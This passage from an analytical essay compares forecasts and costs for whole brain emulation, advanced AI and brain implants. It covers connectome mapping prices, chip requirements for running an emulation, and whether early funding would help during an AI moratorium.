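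Partial results could also help researchers build neuromorphic AI, a use that Sandberg and Bostrom listed as a benefit in 2008. Today's wiring maps probably don't help much, because they leave out the rules of learning, but the danger should grow as researchers start recording how synapses change.

Some people who saw the fly demonstrations worried that the virtual flies were suffering. Mineault replied that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He is almost certainly right that the demonstrations harmed nobody, since a model that is inactive until stimulated, and has no hunger, arousal or memory, has very little to suffer with. But no one can prove that a given network feels nothing, because there is no agreed account of what makes a brain conscious. The case for dismissing the worry also depends on the models lacking features that researchers want to add,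 such as constant activity, chemical signals and learning. A future model of a mouse might have working circuits for pain before it had circuits for relieving pain, and a laboratory could run thousands of copies overnight without anyone watching.

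## Estimates of cost and arrival date

Forecasters have put dates on all three paths, but the dates refer to different events. For AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a poll from April and May 2026 of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. In the first half of the same year, the forecasting team Sentinel estimated when superintelligence would arrive.

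In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Sandberg ran 100,000 computer-generated scenarios for emulation. *What are memories made of* reports a survey of neuroscientists from the mid-2020s. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons gave a personal estimate after leading the 2025 study of the field.

| Source | Event | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 (middle half) |
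| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 | |
| Sentinel | AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2039 | 2028 to 2050 |
| Sandberg | Human brain emulation | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 (middle half) |
| *What are memories made of* | Emulation of at least one human | 2125 | 2075 to 2200 (10% to 90%) |
| Schons | Working model of a generic human brain | Late 2040s, on optimistic assumptions | Possibly 20 to 50 years later |

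The institute's dates apply only if AI reaches the milestone this century, which superforecasters thought 80 per cent likely. Sentinel assumed there would be no catastrophe or deliberate slowdown. Sandberg's dates apply only if emulation is eventually achieved.

Sentinel forecasts a harder milestone than the institute does, yet expects it about a decade earlier. Ruling out a slowdown may explain part of the gap, but these forecasters also seem to disagree about AI itself. Other forecasts concern a narrower milestone. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses the term "Automated Coder" for an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach that point while AI was still poor at other work, such as running a hospital.

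The gap between Schons and the neuroscientists is much wider, at nearly 80 years. Schons expects the first human model to combine data from many brains rather than copy one person. The survey asked about emulation as a way to recover memories from a preserved brain, which is more demanding. Its answer options also jumped from 2095 to 2125, so the median is rough. But the two sources disagree about small animals too. The neuroscientists' median for a worm was 2045. Schons thinks an accurate model of an insect or young fish could arrive within three to eight years, so it should be clear by the mid-2030s which forecast was closer.

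For implants that enhance healthy people, the available dates come from companies that hope to sell them. Neuralink wants to put its device in a healthy person by 2030, and an employee of Conduit expects its headband to write information into the brain by 2035. Neither is a forecast that the device will improve a healthy person's thinking. Safety testing alone would probably last into the 2030s. Ruling out a one-in-a-thousand risk of serious harm takes about 3,000 patients, and only about a hundred people had implanted interfaces by October 2026. If that number doubled every year, it would reach 3,000 in about 2031, and doctors would still have to follow the latest patients for a year or more.

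The middle dates suggest that AI will arrive well before emulation, but the ranges overlap. If the experts' dates for AI and Sandberg's for emulation are treated as independent bell curves, emulation has about a 30 per cent chance of coming first. With Sentinel's dates for AI and the neuroscientists' for emulation, the chance falls to a few per cent.

### The price of a human wiring map

The cost of mapping a neuron and its connections fell from about $16,500 in the first worm map, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on small animals, halving roughly every five years. Mammalian neurons are larger and have more branches, and Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, put the cost for a mouse at over $1,000 per neuron.

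A wiring map of the human brain would cost about a billion dollars at one cent per neuron. At the historical rate of decline, the cost would not fall from $1,000 per neuron to one cent until about 2110. The more hopeful forecasts assume a much faster fall. Zanichelli and colleagues project a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. If that figure applied to human neurons, a human map would cost $86 billion.

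The estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain has fallen since 2023, when the Wellcome Trust put it at $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. Schons now thinks about $100 million could pay for the whole map, because new software cuts the checking about 80-fold and new labels make neurons easier to tell apart. But nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain at that price.

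*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates the cost of scanning a human brain from the speed of electron microscopes. Twenty microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so scanning one would take about 190,000 microscope-years. The memo puts the cost at around $100 billion. Since each microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million and lasts three to five years, the equipment alone could cost from about $19 billion to $630 billion.

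Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper. At its present speed, imaging would take 900,000 microscope-years. Other light microscopes already collect data 56 times faster, though not yet at a fine enough resolution. If engineers can combine that speed with the best tissue preparation, imaging would take 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion. Each extra round of staining to identify more molecules would raise the cost.

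Both totals assume that software does nearly all the checking. In one sample of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, a year's work for 150 million people. Schons also estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion at present equipment prices, but expects the first complete human emulation to cost tens of billions, which assumes that equipment will get cheaper.

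A map leaves out the rules by which neurons change. Scientists could learn these rules by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and measuring the results. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many an emulation would need.

### The cost of running an emulation

A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. A simple program would update each one 10,000 times a second, but almost all of those updates would change nothing, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second. The memo assumes a program that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. The main limit is then memory, because the chips must still hold the state of every synapse. The memo's central estimate is about 2 million gigabytes after the weakest synapses are deleted. An H100, a widely used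 AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so the model would need 25,000 chips, which the memo rounds down to 20,000. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still works after losing so many synapses.

The cost of an hour of human thought is

cost = number of chips × hourly rent ÷ speed

where a speed of 1 means human speed. At $2 an hour each, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. The memo expects an emulation to run at between one and five times human speed, so an hour of thought would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. The table compares this with a professional who costs $200 an hour.

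| Chips | At human speed | At five times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20,000 (100 times the professional) | Not possible |
| 20,000 | $40,000 (200 times) | $8,000 (40 times) |
| 40,000 | $80,000 (400 times) | $16,000 (80 times) |

Ten thousand chips could not reach five times human speed because each would have twice as many neurons to calculate in the same time. In the memo's model, the chips must recalculate every neuron 10,000 times a second regardless of what the synapses do, and that alone takes about 2,300 chips at human speed. An hour of thought would therefore cost at least $4,600, or 23 times the professional's hourly cost, no matter how efficiently engineers handled the synapses.

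The comparison with a professional is still uncertain, because it applies today's prices to a technology that may be decades away. If computing became ten times cheaper each decade, the central estimate would fall to $400 an hour by 2046. At five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human thought would cost $80, less than half the professional's fee.

AI would also benefit from cheaper computing, so the comparison with AI is more robust. Twenty thousand chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current leading model, or about 200 copies of a future model that needed 100 chips. Even 2,300 chips could run more than 140 copies of a current model. The memo also compares the cost of writing 2,000 words. That much text costs 3 to 9 cents from an AI model, but would cost $120,000 from an emulated person who took three hours at human speed. This exaggerates the difference, since a model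 may generate far more text while working out an answer than appears in the answer itself. But even if it generated a thousand times as much, the total would be at most $90, and the emulation would still cost over a thousand times more.

In Hanson's economy of copied workers, a million copies would need 20 billion chips, 200 times the world stock that the memo expects at the end of 2027. Salamon expected a four-year lead to yield four thousand years of thought, but at five times human speed it would yield 20 years.

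A cheaper, approximate copy of the emulation could change most of these results. Engineers might make one by training an ordinary neural network to imitate the emulation, much as AI companies train small models to imitate large ones. The memo cites Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second may be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. Eight H100s could supply that for $16 an hour, about what it costs to run one copy of a leading AI model.

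It is unclear how good such a copy would be. The memo's author thinks a network could probably learn to imitate the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, but is much less confident that it could learn how someone's beliefs change over months or years. Researchers might have to run the full emulation for years to collect training data, at about $350 million per year at human speed, and the emulated person would have to live through those years. Bostrom's worry that a copy might lose its original's conscience would also apply.

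### How soon an emulation could follow advanced AI

The memo predicts AI with general human ability, probably within five to ten years, and emulation about a year or more after that. AI could do the programming, trace the neurons and plan the experiments, but it could not make cells grow much faster. Neurons in a dish take 1 to 3 months to mature, and scientists would need at least two batches, one to work out how neurons change and one to check the answer. The memo allows 3 to 12 months for this, then 2 to 4 months to scan and test a mouse brain and another 2 to 4 months to scan a human one.

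These steps must be done in order. Scientists can't test a mouse emulation without the rules for its neurons, and they would be reckless to destroy a human brain before the method had worked on a mouse. Together the steps take 7 to 20 months. The memo describes about six months as very optimistic and more than a year as realistic, and puts the cost of equipment for the fastest version at about $10 billion.

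Testing could easily take longer. To find out whether a copied person stays sane for a year, researchers must run the copy through a year of its own time, which takes 2.4 months at five times human speed. A superintelligent AI might find a faster way to scan a brain, and the author admits not looking very hard for one. But any method would have to extract an enormous amount of information from a fragile organ, which is good reason to doubt that AI could cut the time to a few days.

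### What earlier funding would buy

If AI keeps improving during that year, emulations will arrive too late to influence how people handle it. The memo therefore asks how much it would help to fund emulation now if governments later agreed to a moratorium on further AI development. Suppose emulation takes T months to build and the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. Finishing Δ months earlier makes a difference only if the moratorium would have collapsed during those months. For a small Δ, the chance of this is about

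hΔ × e^(−hT)

The first factor is the chance that a moratorium that has lasted T months collapses within the next Δ months, and the second is the chance that it lasts T months. Earlier funding helps little if the moratorium is very stable, because emulation will arrive in time anyway, or very fragile, because emulation will arrive too late regardless. The benefit is greatest when h = 1/T, meaning that the moratorium lasts on average as long as emulation takes to build. The benefit is then Δ/(eT), where e is about 2.718.

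The author estimates that spending $100 million now would save 0.3 months. If T is 12 months, the benefit is at most 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or 0.9 per cent. It would be 0.2 per cent if the moratorium lasted three months on average, and 0.4 per cent if it lasted five years.

The memo takes 0.3 per cent as a reasonable figure. It then assumes a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful for safety and, if they would be, a 10 per cent chance that a moratorium is politically possible. It also assumes that emulations would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points if they arrive in time. Multiplying these figures gives a risk reduction of three in a million for the $100 million.

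The formula is sound, but nearly all the inputs are guesses. The 0.3 months, for example, comes from guessing that five years of research by the whole field would save one month, and that $100 million would pay for about 30 per cent of that research. If the months saved, the two probabilities and the size of the benefit were each a third of their true value, the correct answer would be 81 times as large.

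A more serious limitation is that a T of 12 months assumes that advanced AI already exists and can help. Governments might stop AI development before then, as Yudkowsky and Soares want them to. Emulation might then take 20 years, and funding might bring it forward by two. By the same formula, the greatest possible benefit would be about 3.7 per cent, four times as large. The case for funding emulation therefore depends on both when a moratorium starts and how long it lasts.

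Much larger budgets could also change the dates. Fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation, and the memo puts their funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. The author accepts that spending on the scale of AI, hundreds of billions of dollars, would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but thinks it unlikely to happen in time. The field couldn't quickly use even a billion, because building laboratories and training scientists takes years. That is a good reason not to spend a billion dollars next year, but a weaker reason not to spend it steadily over 20 years.

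### The record of past forecasts

The 2008 roadmap for emulation estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing power to run a human brain in real time. A model with simple spiking neurons would need 10^18 operations a second. For this model, it gave 2019 if progress followed the trend for supercomputers, and 2042 if it followed the trend for ordinary computers.

The 2019 date was far too early. An H100 chip performs about 67 trillion operations a second, so the job takes about 15,000 of them. A budget of $1 million would allow $67 per chip, enough to rent one for a day and a half. The slower trend did better, giving 2023 for a budget of $1 billion. That budget allows $67,000 per chip, and an H100 cost less than that by 2023.

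For more detailed neurons, the roadmap estimated a requirement of 10^22 operations a second, and the faster trend implied that a billion-dollar project could afford this by about 2022. Reaching that speed would take 150 million H100s, nearly four times the memo's forecast of the world stock at the end of 2026. But the memo's more efficient program for detailed neurons needs fewer than 10^18 operations a second. The roadmap therefore overestimated both the computing power a billion dollars would buy and the amount an emulation would need.

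The 2008 roadmap was also wrong about what would hold the field back. It identified no obvious obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation at the time, and listed computing power and money for scanning as the most likely limits on large emulations. Computers can now run as many simplified neurons as a human brain contains, but nobody has faithfully emulated even a worm, mainly because there is too little experimental data.

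Sandberg's model also emphasises computers, which were the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of its scenarios. He called its inputs his own guesses and showed how much they matter. When he used a different history of computer prices, the chance of emulation before 2040 rose from 2.4 to 10 per cent, and the share of scenarios in which computers never become good enough rose from 20 to 51 per cent.

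Money has not guaranteed progress either. The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013 with roughly €1 billion over a decade. The project took up related goals from the earlier Blue Brain Project, and Schons writes that several of them proved harder to reach than expected. The roadmap's main forecast, which is not yet due, was that humans would be emulated before 2050 if models of neurons' electrical behaviour were enough, and simple mammals one or two decades earlier. If no one has emulated a mouse by 2040, that forecast will look poor too.

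Good and Minsky expected human-level machines far too soon, but recent forecasters have more often underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

The same thing may be happening with the institute's 2026 poll. The institute asked when AI would succeed at least 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median answer was 2030 from experts, 2028 from superforecasters and 2037 from the public. By November, the best publicly available models were succeeding half the time on tasks of 27 hours. Even if they succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on two-hour tasks, at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months they would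 reach eight hours in about seven months, by the middle of 2027. The experts' date of 2050 for whole occupations may be too late for the same reason, though software tests have been a poor guide to how soon AI can do entire jobs.

The estimates of scanning costs are more reliable than any of the dates because they start from measured quantities, such as brain size and microscope speed, but they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The memo's estimates of running costs depend on an untested way of simplifying the brain, and its author relied heavily on Claude for the calculations. A few specialists should check the arithmetic before anyone spends $100 million based on these estimates.
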